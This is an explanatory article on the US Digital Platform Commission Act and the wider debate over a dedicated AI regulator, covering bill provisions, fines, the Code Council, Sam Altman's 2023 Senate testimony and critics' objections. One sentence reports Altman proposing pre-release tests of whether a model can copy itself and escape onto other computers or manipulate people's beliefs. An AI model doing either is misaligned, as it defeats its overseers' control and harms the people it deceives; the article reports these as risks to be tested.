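# The Digital Platform Commission Act and the debate over a dedicated AI regulator

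## Where the idea of a federal digital commission came from, up to May 2023

The Digital Platform Commission Act is an unpassed bill in the United States Congress that would create a federal agency to regulate online platforms and, in its later versions, artificial intelligence. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced it in May 2022. A year later he and Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, reintroduced it, rewritten to cover AI, and it died in committee. In September 2026 the two senators released another version, under which the agency would also check the most capable AI models before their release.

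The proposal is relevant to the wider debate over whether the United States needs a dedicated AI regulator, a single public body whose main job is to make and enforce rules for AI. It makes that debate easier to follow because its text provides for commissioners, a budget and a limit on fines.

### Sector regulators and enforcers of general law

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Congress passes a statute that creates the agency, states its purpose and defines whom it may regulate, and usually leaves the details to agency rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, responds to the main objections and adopts a final rule, which binds companies much as a statute does. Anyone the rule harms can argue in court that the agency exceeded its statutory authority or ignored the evidence. Congress delegates partly because few of its members know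 pharmacology or radio engineering, and partly because an agency can revise a rule without a new vote in both houses.

Some agencies regulate one industry. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees broadcasting and telephone networks, and a television station needs an FCC licence to go on air. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a drug maker to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Agencies like these hire people who know the field, and they can set conditions before harm occurs. The FCC is also an independent agency, led by several commissioners with fixed terms to limit the president's influence, while the FDA is part of the health department.

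The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce general laws against monopoly and, in the FTC's case, against unfair or deceptive business practices, across nearly the whole economy. They mostly investigate a company after a suspected violation and then sue or settle, and the resulting order binds only that company. The FTC can write some rules, but *Time for a new digital regulatory authority*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings in favour of a new agency, criticises the FTC's lack of broad rulemaking authority. Most of the early argument for a digital regulator was based on the difference between rules set in advance, which lawyers call *ex ante*, and enforcement after the event, which they call *ex post*.

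### The case for a digital regulator before 2022

The proposal took shape in 2019 and was then aimed at companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. That year Harold Feld, a senior vice president at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, wrote a book called *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*. Public Knowledge later developed his concept into a design for an independent "Digital Platform Commission" modeled on the FCC, with a research arm and powers over competition and consumer protection. Feld was worried about free expression and privacy as well as prices, so he saw a regulatory gap that extended beyond antitrust.

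Economists reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In September 2019 the Stigler Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, published the findings of more than 30 academics, policymakers and other experts (*Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms*, 2019). The committee recommended a new "Digital Authority", according to Chicago Booth's *The new monopolies*. Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at Yale, chaired the subcommittee on market structure and antitrust. Her group was concerned that consumer habits, the cost structure of the business and past misconduct had made it extremely hard for newcomers to challenge large platforms. Without that threat, platforms have little reason to treat their users well. When Scott Morton endorsed Bennet's bill in 2022, she singled out data portability, which lets users take their data to a rival, and interoperability, which lets rival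 services connect to one another. Both remedies need technical standards and constant upkeep, which a regulator is better suited to handle than a judge.

In August 2020, Tom Wheeler, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman proposed a Digital Platform Agency in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* Their proposal was the fullest version of the argument and the closest to the later bill. Wheeler had chaired the FCC, Verveer had been a lawyer there, and Kimmelman had worked on antitrust at the Justice Department. Wheeler told Axios, in *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020), that he hoped a new administration would take up the idea.

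Wheeler and colleagues' main example against relying on antitrust was the government's lawsuit against American Express over its dealings with merchants. The government sued in October 2010, and the courts did not finally resolve the case until June 2018. Like many digital companies, American Express runs a two-sided platform, serving shoppers on one side and shops on the other. Whatever the merits of the ruling, Wheeler and colleagues argued, nearly eight years is too long in a market that can turn over completely in that time. They also objected to the doctrine courts had absorbed since the 1970s from the "Chicago School" of economists. It held that most government intervention in competition does more harm than good, and that market power should be judged by its effect on consumers, chiefly through prices. That test is hard to apply to services that charge users nothing.

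They wanted Congress to write two old common-law duties into statute instead of relying on case-by-case suits. The duty of care requires a business to look for the harms its product may cause and reduce them. Their example was a 1916 ruling that held Buick liable for a faulty wooden wheel made by another firm. The duty to deal requires whoever controls an essential service to offer it to everyone, as a medieval ferryman had to carry anyone who wished to cross. The FTC would keep its existing work, and the new agency would cover what fell outside the FTC's limited authority.

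Rulemaking is slow too, as Wheeler and his two colleagues conceded. They called the ordinary procedure cumbersome and wanted the agency to develop enforceable codes of conduct with the industry, through a body they named the Code Council, while keeping the power to act alone. Regulators of railways and telephones had often required approval in advance, which the three thought unsuited to fast-moving technology. When companies invoked "permissionless innovation", they replied that nobody was proposing to make innovators ask permission, though by 2023 somebody was proposing it.

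Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University thought oversight of digital companies was too scattered. He endorsed the 2022 bill as a step towards a single independent agency that would supervise them, supplement the competition and consumer authorities, and write rules for the particular risks that dominant platforms create.

Some of the companies were becoming more open to the idea. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a focused federal agency, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Welch at a congressional hearing that one "could be very effective and positive". The chief executives of Alphabet and Twitter declined to answer the same question. Brookings argued that a federal regulator was in the companies' interest because it would be easier to deal with than a different set of rules from each state and foreign government.

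### Bennet's first bill, May 2022

Bennet introduced the bill, S. 4201, on 12 May 2022. By then, Congress had held several angry hearings about technology companies but passed little legislation. Zahn (2022), in *Senate bill would create federal watchdog for Big Tech*, linked the new push to disclosures by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, and to an agreement among European lawmakers on a law to regulate the sector closely.

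In *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), the Office of Senator Michael Bennet argued against leaving platform oversight to the FTC and the Justice Department. It said both agencies lack expert staff, resources and a technical culture, and must watch the entire economy. It also said that existing statutes leave them reacting to one case at a time when the sector needs long-term rules, and that antitrust and consumer law miss much of what worried Bennet, such as disinformation, addiction and the collapse of local journalism. He cited as precedents the FDA, which he traced to 1906 and the meatpacking scandal; the FCC, created in 1934; and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 crash.

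These complaints call for different remedies. Congress could address a shortage of staff and money by giving the FTC more of both. If the problem is that the statutes allow only after-the-fact cases about competition and deception, Congress has to write a new law, though the FTC could still enforce it. The case for a new agency therefore depends on the claim about focus and culture, that an agency policing the whole economy will never give one industry sustained attention. That claim is plausible, but it is the hardest of Bennet's points to prove.

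Bennet proposed a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission. The president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party. According to *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022), a summary from Bennet's office, the Commission could write rules, investigate companies and fine them up to 15 percent of a platform's annual global revenue. It could also place the largest services in a more strictly regulated class of "systemically important" platforms. Its budget would start at $100 million and reach $500 million by 2027. After five years, an independent panel would report on whether the Commission should continue to exist.

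The bill drew on the 2020 paper, including the name of its Code Council, and Wheeler, Verveer, Feld, Scott Morton and MacCarthy all endorsed the bill. The Council would have 18 members, drawn from platforms, from public-interest groups and academia, and from technical fields. It would have between six months and a year to recommend a code, and the Commission would then have 45 to 90 days to accept or reject it, so a code would take roughly seven and a half to fifteen months. That is faster than the American Express case, but longer than the gap between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and its release of the successor model, GPT-4, the following March.

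The bill already mentioned AI, but in a narrow role. It defined an "algorithmic process" as computation, including AI, that determines how a platform presents information to its users, such as the order of posts or search results. The drafters did not have in mind programs that write the posts themselves.

Marshall Van Alstyne of Boston University doubted that an expert agency could match the technology industry's resources. He told TechTarget, in *Policymaker proposes commission to oversee digital platforms*, that the industry would outspend nearly any body the government could fund. He suggested making enough information available for rival companies to monitor and report one another, since they have the talent and motive to do so.

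Bennet was the bill's only sponsor. Its legislative history in LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022) has a single entry, the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it. A week later Welch, then a member of the House, introduced a companion bill there, which was referred to three committees, according to LegiScan. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. By then Welch had won a seat in the Senate and ChatGPT had been out for a month.

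### The week of 16 to 18 May 2023

On Tuesday 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senators compared AI with social media. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and now had the same choice over AI. Altman told Senator Amy Klobuchar, "This is not social media. This is different," according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

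In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a certain threshold of capability, with internal and external testing before release. He went further at the hearing. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a reactor without a licence, and asked whether Altman would accept an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" that could grant and revoke licences. Altman said he would be enthusiastic. Later, when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific reforms, Altman himself proposed an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He also proposed a set of safety tests that a model must pass before deployment (for instance, whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers)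 and audits by independent experts.

Two further exchanges narrowed the proposal. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology. Altman answered that he meant systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work, rather than the models of the day. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how to decide which models would need a license. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred a test of what the model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, independent researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules.

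Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also backed an agency and wanted safety reviews like the FDA's before any system reached 100 million people. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

A licence for powerful models differs from a commission for platforms, though the hearing tended to conflate them. Bennet's 2022 bill would have regulated companies for their role as intermediaries, considering how many people used them daily, how much news passed through them, and how badly a business would suffer if shut out. Altman's scheme would regulate companies according to what their models can do. Because it would license development as well as release, it could cover a laboratory with no customers yet, but it would not require a licence for Facebook as a social network, however many people used it.

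The 2022 bill was poorly suited to ChatGPT. A service could count as systemically important only if it had significant engagement among its users, through groups or shared posts. Altman described ChatGPT to Klobuchar as a "single-player experience". If that was accurate, ChatGPT would have fallen outside this more strictly regulated class, whatever its size or abilities.

The two plans also differed in when the government would step in. Under ordinary rules, a platform can operate without prior approval and answers for violations afterwards, whereas a developer that needs a licence must satisfy the government first. Wheeler and colleagues had ruled out prior approval in 2020, but Altman, the head of a leading company, was now requesting it, though only for a handful of models. His written statement also called for many kinds of experts to draft and update safety standards, a process similar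 to a Code Council.

Welch told the witnesses he had concluded that "we absolutely have to have an agency" to deal with social media and AI together. He said he and Bennet would reintroduce their bill that year. Drawing on Graham's reactor comparison, he then said nobody should build an AI system without a licence and independent tests. Their bill contained no such licence, and they added a pre-release review of models only in 2026.

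They introduced the new version, S. 1671, on Thursday 18 May. Welch's remarks show that the bill was already in preparation before Altman spoke, but the timing helped, as Axios reported that the idea of a new agency had "gained steam" after the hearing. The senators had expanded the definition of a platform to include services whose content is "primarily generated by algorithmic processes", according to Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency*. This brought chatbots within the bill's scope. Axios also expected that Republican support for a new federal agency would be hard to win, and the bill went to the same Senate committee where its predecessor had died.

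## What the May 2023 bill would have done

S. 1671 kept the 2022 bill's five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission, with no more than three members from one party. The president would pick the chair, and each member would serve a five-year term. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) bars commissioners from holding another job or a financial interest in a company that the Commission significantly regulates. It does not stagger their first terms, so if the Senate confirmed all five members in a single year, their terms would also end in a single year, although members could stay on until their successors took office.

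The bill authorised $100 million for the Commission in fiscal year 2023, $200 million in 2024, $300 million in 2025, $450 million in 2026 and $500 million a year from 2027 to 2032, a total of $4.05 billion over ten years. An authorisation only permits funding, so Congress would still have had to vote the money each year. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2022) shows that the first version of the bill had the same starting year. The senators kept it, so the first $100 million was for a fiscal year with less than five months left.

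Several provisions address Bennet's complaint that existing agencies lack technical staff. The Commission would prioritize hiring people with backgrounds in fields such as computer science and data science, and would run a research office with at least 20 employees. It could also train unpaid volunteers, such as software engineers, to watch for violations.

Section 4 gives the Commission seven purposes:

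- access to platforms for civic engagement, education and economic opportunity
- access to government services and public safety
- competition that encourages innovation and lowers prices
- prevention of harmful concentrations of private power over critical digital infrastructure
- a marketplace of ideas with a diversity of views
- protection of consumers from deceptive, unfair or abusive practices
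- algorithmic processes that are "fair, transparent, and safe"

The bill does not rank its goals, which can conflict. A rule requiring platforms to open their systems to rivals would help competition but could expose users' data. The commissioners would have had to settle such conflicts with little guidance from Congress.

Much of this language comes from communications law. The Commission would pursue its purposes "consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity", the test the FCC uses to decide whether to grant a licence under U.S. Code's *Application for license*. The clause on appointing five commissioners nearly repeats the FCC's in U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission*. The aim of serving all the people of the United States "so far as possible" comes from U.S. Congress' *The Communications Act of 1934* (1934). In a letter to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer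 that September, Bennet (2023) likened the Commission to the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The bill contains borrowed text that its drafters did not fully adapt. One clause requires the Commission to send its investigation reports to any "digital platform or licensee" named in a complaint, though the bill creates no licences. Another cites a section 9(e) on the repeal of earlier rules, but section 9 has no such subsection. These slips would be easy to fix. The borrowed purpose clause is a bigger problem, because the FCC applies the "public interest" test to individual applications from stations, and the new Commission would have had no applications to decide.

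### What the senators changed for AI

Most of the drafting for AI consists of phrases inserted into the older bill, as a comparison with Welch's 2022 House companion makes clear.

| Provision | 2022 text | 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| "Algorithmic process" | Computation that determines how a platform orders or presents information | Also computation that makes a decision or generates content |
| "Digital platform" | Includes services that offer their own goods and services directly | Adds "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes" |
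| Findings | Nothing on generative AI | Generative AI threatens to magnify the harms that platforms already cause |
| Possible rules for systemically important platforms | Fair and transparent algorithms; public risk assessments on harmful content | Adds auditing, accountability and explainability of algorithms; risk assessments also cover harms from algorithms |
| Code Council | Drafts codes and standards for platforms | Expressly includes transparency and accountability for algorithms |
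| Children | No age provisions | Age-appropriate design code and age verification standards |

The new definition of an algorithmic process would have the widest effect. The 2022 bill already listed safe algorithmic processes among the Commission's purposes, but the term covered little more than feeds and search results. The 2023 bill added content generation to the definition, so the same purpose, with its wording unchanged, would extend to what a chatbot writes.

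The new finding has no legal force of its own, but it shows how the sponsors thought about the technology. They largely repeat the 2022 bill's list of harms from platforms, then warn that generative AI could make those harms worse. They list no harm that would arise from AI alone.

Section 5(b) of the amended bill would have given the Commission 180 days from the confirmation of its third member to determine whether to write rules requiring certain platforms to carry out audits and public risk assessments. The law firm Akin's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) describes the audits and assessments as requirements of the bill, but the Commission could have decided against them. The 2022 text already included the risk assessments.

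The only substantive rule that the bill required by a fixed date was an age-appropriate design code, which concerned children's use of online services in general. The Commission would have had to adopt the code within the same 180 days, with data privacy standards and a list of prohibited design features and data practices. Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) compared it to the codes in Britain and California. The Commission would have chosen which companies the code covered, and the bill did not limit that choice to the largest platforms. For age verification, the Commission would only have had to begin developing standards within 180 days. The Hill's *Colorado senator proposes special regulator for Big Tech and AI* (2023) reported that these standards were "for AI", but nothing in the bill's text confines them to AI.

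### A chatbot company with $10 billion in revenue

The bill exempts news organisations, companies for which online sales are a trivial part of their business, and small platforms, a term the Small Business Administration would define. These exemptions would not cover a hypothetical company with $10 billion in annual global revenue, all of it from a chatbot that holds one-to-one conversations. It is less clear whether such a company would be a digital platform in the first place.

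Section 3 defines a digital platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary for interactions between users "and" between users and a seller, which may be the service itself. The chatbot meets the second half of the definition because of the phrase about generated content, but it does not connect its users to one another. If a service must do both, the chatbot is not a digital platform and the Commission has no jurisdiction over it. The Congressional Research Service summary, reproduced in Congress Docket's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, also uses "and". The sponsors' own summary, Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023), uses "or".

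The sponsors' reading is probably better. An online shop that sells only its own goods does not connect its customers to one another, yet the bill mentions direct sellers and exempts those for which online sales are trivial. That exemption would do very little if the definition already excluded such shops. Still, a company facing a large fine would have good reason to contest the word in court, and the drafters could have avoided the problem by changing it.

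Suppose the company loses that fight. The Commission would then ask whether the chatbot is systemically important. Section 10 has four conditions:

1. The platform is open to the public on one side.
2. It has "significant engagement among users", for instance through groups or shared posts.
3. It does business mainly across state or national borders.
4. It has significant nationwide economic, social or political impacts, which the Commission would first have to define by rule.

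The company easily meets the first and third conditions. It could well meet the fourth, because the Commission may consider daily users, market power, how much businesses depend on the platform to reach customers, and how badly being excluded from it would hurt someone. It fails the second because its users engage with the chatbot, not with each other. The senators rewrote other parts of the bill for AI but left the second condition as it was in 2022.

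The rules under section 5(b) on fair algorithms, audits, explainability and risk assessments apply only to designated platforms. They would therefore not cover the company, but could cover a social network that offered the same chatbot alongside its feed. The company might qualify for designation if it added popular group chats, even though this would not change what the model can do.

The Commission's only other route would be section 9, which allows it to write rules to carry out the Act for any digital platform. Since safe algorithmic processes are among the Act's purposes, it could try to regulate the chatbot that way. The company would answer that Congress meant rules on algorithms to apply only to systemically important platforms. I doubt a court would find that conclusive, because section 9 also calls for the Commission to tailor its rules to a platform's size and dominance, but the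 argument is plausible enough to delay a rule.

If the company knowingly broke a rule, the Commission could fine it for each violation and for each day that a violation continued. A year's penalties could not exceed 15 percent of the platform's global revenue in the preceding year, or $1.5 billion for a platform that earned $10 billion. Restitution to victims would not count toward that cap. If a larger company runs such a service through a separable unit, the bill treats only the unit as the platform. A chatbot earning $10 billion inside a group earning $300 billion would apparently face the same $1.5 billion cap, although 15 percent of the group's revenue would be $45 billion.

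Designation would also expose the company to fines for late reports. The Commission could require annual reports from systemically important platforms, and the fine for a late one would be $10,000 a day for the first 30 days. After that, the Commission could set the daily amount, up to 1 percent of the previous year's global revenue. On the most natural reading, that is as much as $100 million a day for this company.

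### How long a code would take

The Commission could write rules itself or ask the Code Council for a draft. The Council's 18 seats would be divided equally among platform representatives, public-interest and academic members, and technical experts. At least three of the platform members would have to represent systemically important platforms. The Commission's chair would appoint all members to staggered three-year terms, subject to the other commissioners' approval. Members other than the platform representatives could not have a financial interest in a company with a significant stake in the regulation, unless the Commission waived the rule because the interest was minimal. The Council would meet in public every month and could send the Commission minority views along with a draft.

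The Council would vote on a draft code, such as one on how chatbots disclose their sources, 180 to 360 days after the process began. The Commission would then take public comments for 45 to 90 days, so these two stages alone would last 225 to 450 days. It would then decide whether to adopt, reject or modify the draft, and would publish its reasons and put the decision into effect through ordinary rulemaking.

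In the bill's official text, the 45 to 90 days are only the comment period. The bill sets no deadline for the Commission's decision or the final rule, and it is unclear whether ordinary rulemaking would require a second round of comments. Bennet's office described the 45 to 90 days as the time limit for the decision, which would end the whole process within about fifteen months. Under the bill's text, fifteen months is closer to when the Commission could start deciding on a slow-moving code than to when companies would have to obey it.

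Setting up the Council would also take time, because it needs members from systemically important platforms, and no platform could have that status until the Commission had defined "nationwide impacts" by rule and made its first designations. The Commission would probably have reached its 180-day deadlines before it had a complete Council. The bill allows for this by calling for the Council's input only "as appropriate". The children's code would also skip the Council's 180 to 360 days but would still need the comment period, leaving the new agency at most 135 days for everything else.

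The Commission would have to review each code at least once every five years. That interval is reasonable for a standard on moving data between social networks but long for AI, given that ChatGPT was less than six months old when the senators introduced the bill.

### Who could enforce it

The Commission could demand "full and complete information" from platforms, including about data flows. If it believed someone had violated the Act or was about to, it could order them to stop or to pay restitution. The Commission or the attorney general would go to a federal district court to enforce an order against a company that refused to comply.

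Without waiting for the Commission, anyone who claimed that a platform had damaged them could sue in federal court to enforce the Act and its rules, and a state attorney general could sue on behalf of the state's residents. A person, city or state could instead complain to the Commission, which would forward the complaint to the platform. If the platform did not resolve it, the Commission would have to investigate and could award damages. If the complaint was about whether a practice was lawful, the Commission would have to issue a final order within 180 days of the filing. The Commission could not dismiss a complaint merely because the complainant had suffered no direct damage.

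Plaintiffs would have little to sue over in the early years, because the Act itself places few duties on platforms beyond supplying information and answering complaints. Nearly all the obligations that matter to users would come from rules the Commission had yet to write. Once those rules existed, private plaintiffs and 50 state attorneys general could enforce them even if a later Commission did not.

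The bill would also have given the Commission a role in reviewing mergers. Companies planning a large merger must already notify the FTC and the Justice Department under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. If a systemically important platform was buying or being bought, the notice would also have gone to the Commission, which could have advised whether the deal violated any of the seven purposes in section 4. The FTC and the Justice Department would have had to give that advice "substantial weight". They could have rejected a merger based on that advice even if the merger broke no antitrust law, for instance because it would reduce the diversity of views. *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate* (Hendrix, 2022) reported the same power in the first version of the bill. The two agencies ordinarily need a court to block a merger, and the bill includes no guidance on how a judge should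 weigh a goal like a "robust and competitive marketplace of ideas" against the fact that a purchase is lawful.

Otherwise the FTC and the Justice Department would keep their powers. They would have to consult the Commission when they examined how platforms affect competition, consumers or democratic institutions, and the Commission would have to consult them.

A company would have 30 days to appeal a decision to the federal appeals court in Washington or in its home region. The sponsors' summary mentions district courts instead, which would add a layer of review. A platform could also ask the Commission to stop applying a particular rule, which is called forbearance. If the Commission did not grant the petition within 18 months, or 21 with an extension, the petition would lapse and the rule would stand.

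The bill also kept the independent review after five years. The president and the four party leaders in Congress would each choose two members of a ten-member panel. The Commission would not close automatically, whatever the panel advised. The bill sets only an earliest date for the review, so a president could delay it.

### What the bill left out

The 2023 bill has no licensing scheme. A one-page summary from Senator Michael Bennet's office, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), cites the FDA, the FCC and the FAA as precedents. All three agencies can withhold permission in their fields, but the Commission could not have kept a chatbot off the market by refusing to license it.

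The bill also would not have required anyone to test a model before release. The audits in section 5(b) concern platforms' algorithms, and the Commission would have had nothing to regulate at a laboratory that had trained a powerful model but offered no service to the public. An ambitious Commission might have tried to derive a testing requirement from the word "safe" in section 4, but Congress usually grants that kind of power in detail.

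No provision deals with catastrophic risk. The bill advises the Commission to anticipate "broad economic, societal, and political risks of harm", but the harms it names come from social media and online commerce. It does not mention the dangers that Altman had raised that week, such as AI helping people create biological agents.

The bill would have left states largely free to pass their own laws on platforms and AI. The only restriction, in section 12, would have barred a "State commission" from continuing to enforce a Commission rule after the Commission decided to stop applying it. The bill does not define "State commission", a term from telephone regulation for the body that oversees utilities. This restriction is far narrower than general preemption, so S. 1671 would not have replaced 50 sets of state rules with one federal set.

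The bill also set no explicit limit on the president's power to dismiss commissioners. Bennet's office wanted a Commission modeled on the FDA, the FCC and the FAA, which it described as "dedicated independent agencies." The fixed terms and the limit of three members per party would have made it harder for one president to fill every seat with allies. But a president who disliked a decision could have argued that nothing in the Act prevented firing the commissioners who had voted for it.

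## The arguments for and against a new agency, 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a series of AI Insight Forums to hear how Congress should regulate AI. Bennet gave several interviews that week in favour of a new agency. His office collected them in *As Tech CEOs Come to Washington, Bennet Pushes For New Federal Body* (2023). "I don't think Congress will ever effectively legislate," he said in one. He doubted the White House would do any better, and he thought leaving the matter to the courts would be "a huge mistake". He argued that an agency with expert staff might not move "at light speed", but would be faster than Congress.

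Bennet repeated the argument in his letter to Schumer the following week. He wrote that an independent regulator could turn broad principles into practice and adapt its rules as technology developed. He cited the creation of the FTC and the FDA as precedents, even though much of the case for the bill is that the FTC cannot do this job.

Tom Wheeler's explanation, at a Brookings panel that October, was that the older agencies' statutes date from the industrial era, according to TechTarget's *Senators defend new federal agency for tackling big tech*. As chairman of the FCC, he had worked under a law written in 1934, "when television didn't even exist". But a new commission's statute would age too, and S. 1671 borrowed much of its language from that law. The sponsors guarded against ageing by giving the commission a broad mandate. A commission charged with keeping algorithms "safe" needs no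 new statute each time the algorithms change, although many critics disliked this breadth.

Bennet told Axios that the agency would arrive at its rules "through a common-law regulatory approach". Judges build common law one decision at a time, and the Commission could have worked the same way by deciding complaints. This approach suits a technology whose problems nobody can list in advance. Bennet had criticised the FTC for the same reactive, case-by-case method. But the Commission could also have written general rules, and it would have gained experience faster by hearing only cases about platforms.

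In January 2024 Bennet wrote to Schumer again, this time with Welch, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. The senators said that "piecemeal efforts to regulate technology have failed" (U.S. Senate, 2024). They blamed social media companies for 15 years of damage to competition, privacy and children's mental health. The senators argued that separate laws on privacy, national security and online safety would leave gaps, and that companies would exploit the divisions between agencies. They also warned Schumer not to "fixate on AI" and ignore the rest of the industry.

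The history of social media is weaker evidence for this than the senators suggested. Congress had passed few piecemeal laws on platforms and no comprehensive privacy law, so the record mostly shows what happens when Congress does very little. Whatever kept it from passing a privacy law could also keep it from creating an agency. The sponsors' best answer is that Congress would need to overcome its reluctance only once, because the agency could then write later rules.

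### The Warren–Graham bill

Graham and Warren had already introduced their own bill, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023), or S. 2597, on 27 July 2023. It would also create a commission for digital platforms, but unlike S. 1671, it would require the operator of any platform that the commission designates as dominant to hold a licence. An operator without one would lose its status as a corporation under federal law.

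A licence would be easy to get because the licensing office "shall grant" one to each designated operator, although a foreign applicant would face a national security review and could be refused. The system's main power would be revocation, which the office could request from the commission. The commission would consider whether the company had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm, and had failed to deal with the causes. The company would have 180 days to respond, and the commission would have up to 180 more to rule. A revocation would bar the company from operating in the United States, starting a year after the ruling or a year after the courts had upheld it. If both sides used all their time, the company would keep operating for about two years even without a court case.

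The bill would also require the chief executive, the finance chief and the head of information security to certify each year that the company was obeying the main parts of the law. Anyone who knowingly made a false statement in the certification could go to prison for up to five years.

The licence depends on whether a company runs a dominant platform, and the licensing provisions do not require anyone to test an AI model before release. This makes it quite different from the licence for nuclear reactors that Graham brought up in May.

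S. 2597 shows that a new agency had some Republican support. Axios noted that Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, had included an agency in the framework he proposed with Richard Blumenthal. But Bennet admitted to Axios that there was "some trepidation" among Republicans about creating one, and TechTarget listed the lack of bipartisan support as an obstacle to his bill.

### Would a new agency duplicate the old ones?

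Christina Montgomery of IBM, who had opposed a new agency at the May hearing, gave her reasons a week later in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, an opinion article in The Hill. She argued against any single AI regulator and did not discuss Bennet's bill. She wrote that the Federal Railroad Administration understands railways and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration understands cars, but a new AI agency would know neither industry, take years to set up and add another layer of approval. She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency" by giving existing regulators more technical staff, helped by a central office of experts with no power to regulate.

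In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) added that Congress should look for gaps in the agencies' powers, preempt similar state laws and leave enforcement to regulators instead of private lawsuits. S. 1671 would have allowed private suits and left most state law alone, so IBM had reasons besides duplication to dislike it.

Others also doubted that a new agency was needed. In *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, compared an AI regulator to having one agency regulate all human decisions. She was responding to the licensing proposals at the May hearing. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, who favours tougher rules for technology companies, was discussing Bennet's 2022 bill when he told The Spectator he was not sure it took "a whole new agency".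 He preferred narrower laws for existing agencies to enforce.

In June 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that it opposed a "Department of AI". It preferred that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, advise the regulators of each industry. OpenAI and Microsoft called for a new agency in the same consultation, according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*.

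A weakness of Google's plan is that companies may ignore NIST's standards. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, accepted a central agency advising the others in its *Statement on Google's AI Principles*, but only if that agency had "real regulatory authority". At the May hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono raised a problem with Montgomery's approach. American Banker's *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks* quotes her saying that AI's "vastness" would require "more than looking at the use of it", since the same system can tell a joke or help run an election misinformation scheme.

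The fullest reply came from Nicholas Garcia, a lawyer at Public Knowledge, which had long campaigned for a platform regulator. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2023) conceded most of Montgomery's point. He agreed that agencies for employment, housing and consumer finance were already applying their laws to AI, and that discrimination "is still discrimination" when it results from software. He wanted those agencies to continue this work with more technologists. But he thought someone also had to find the gaps between them, set standards for the government's own AI systems and represent the country in international talks. He said Congress could create a new agency for this or greatly expand an existing one.

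I find the duplication objection convincing for AI in lending, hiring or railways, where a regulator already knows the business. It is much weaker for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the danger exists before anyone has chosen an industry to use the model in. That gap is a reason for some central authority over powerful models, but a weaker reason for S. 1671, which would not have required anyone to test them.

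Google has since moved partway toward supporting a dedicated AI regulator. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. The organization would set binding standards for the most capable models and oversee annual audits. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework. For ordinary AI products, Google still wants the government to rely on existing law, amended where necessary.

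### Innovation and the record of older agencies

Thomas Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, criticized the 2022 bill in *The Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be a Big Mistake* (RealClearPolicy, 2022). He thought the bill covered "just about everything" platforms do and noted that neither the Commission nor the Code Council had to show that a rule's benefits would exceed its costs. He argued that American technology had flourished under light regulation, while Europe had produced none of the great technology companies.

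Bennet had claimed that expert agencies write timely and durable rules, and Lenard responded with examples of their failures. The Interstate Commerce Commission stopped railways from dropping unprofitable services until the railways faced bankruptcy, and in trucking it let rate bureaus, which were legal cartels, keep prices high. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept air fares high until deregulation brought them down. The FCC delayed mobile telephones for years.

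Most of these failures involved control over prices, services or entry to a market. S. 1671 aimed to lower prices through competition and did not require licenses, so the railway and airline cases provide little evidence of how its proposed commission would have handled rules on data portability or risk assessments. The mobile telephone case is more worrying for a regulator that must approve products before the public can use them.

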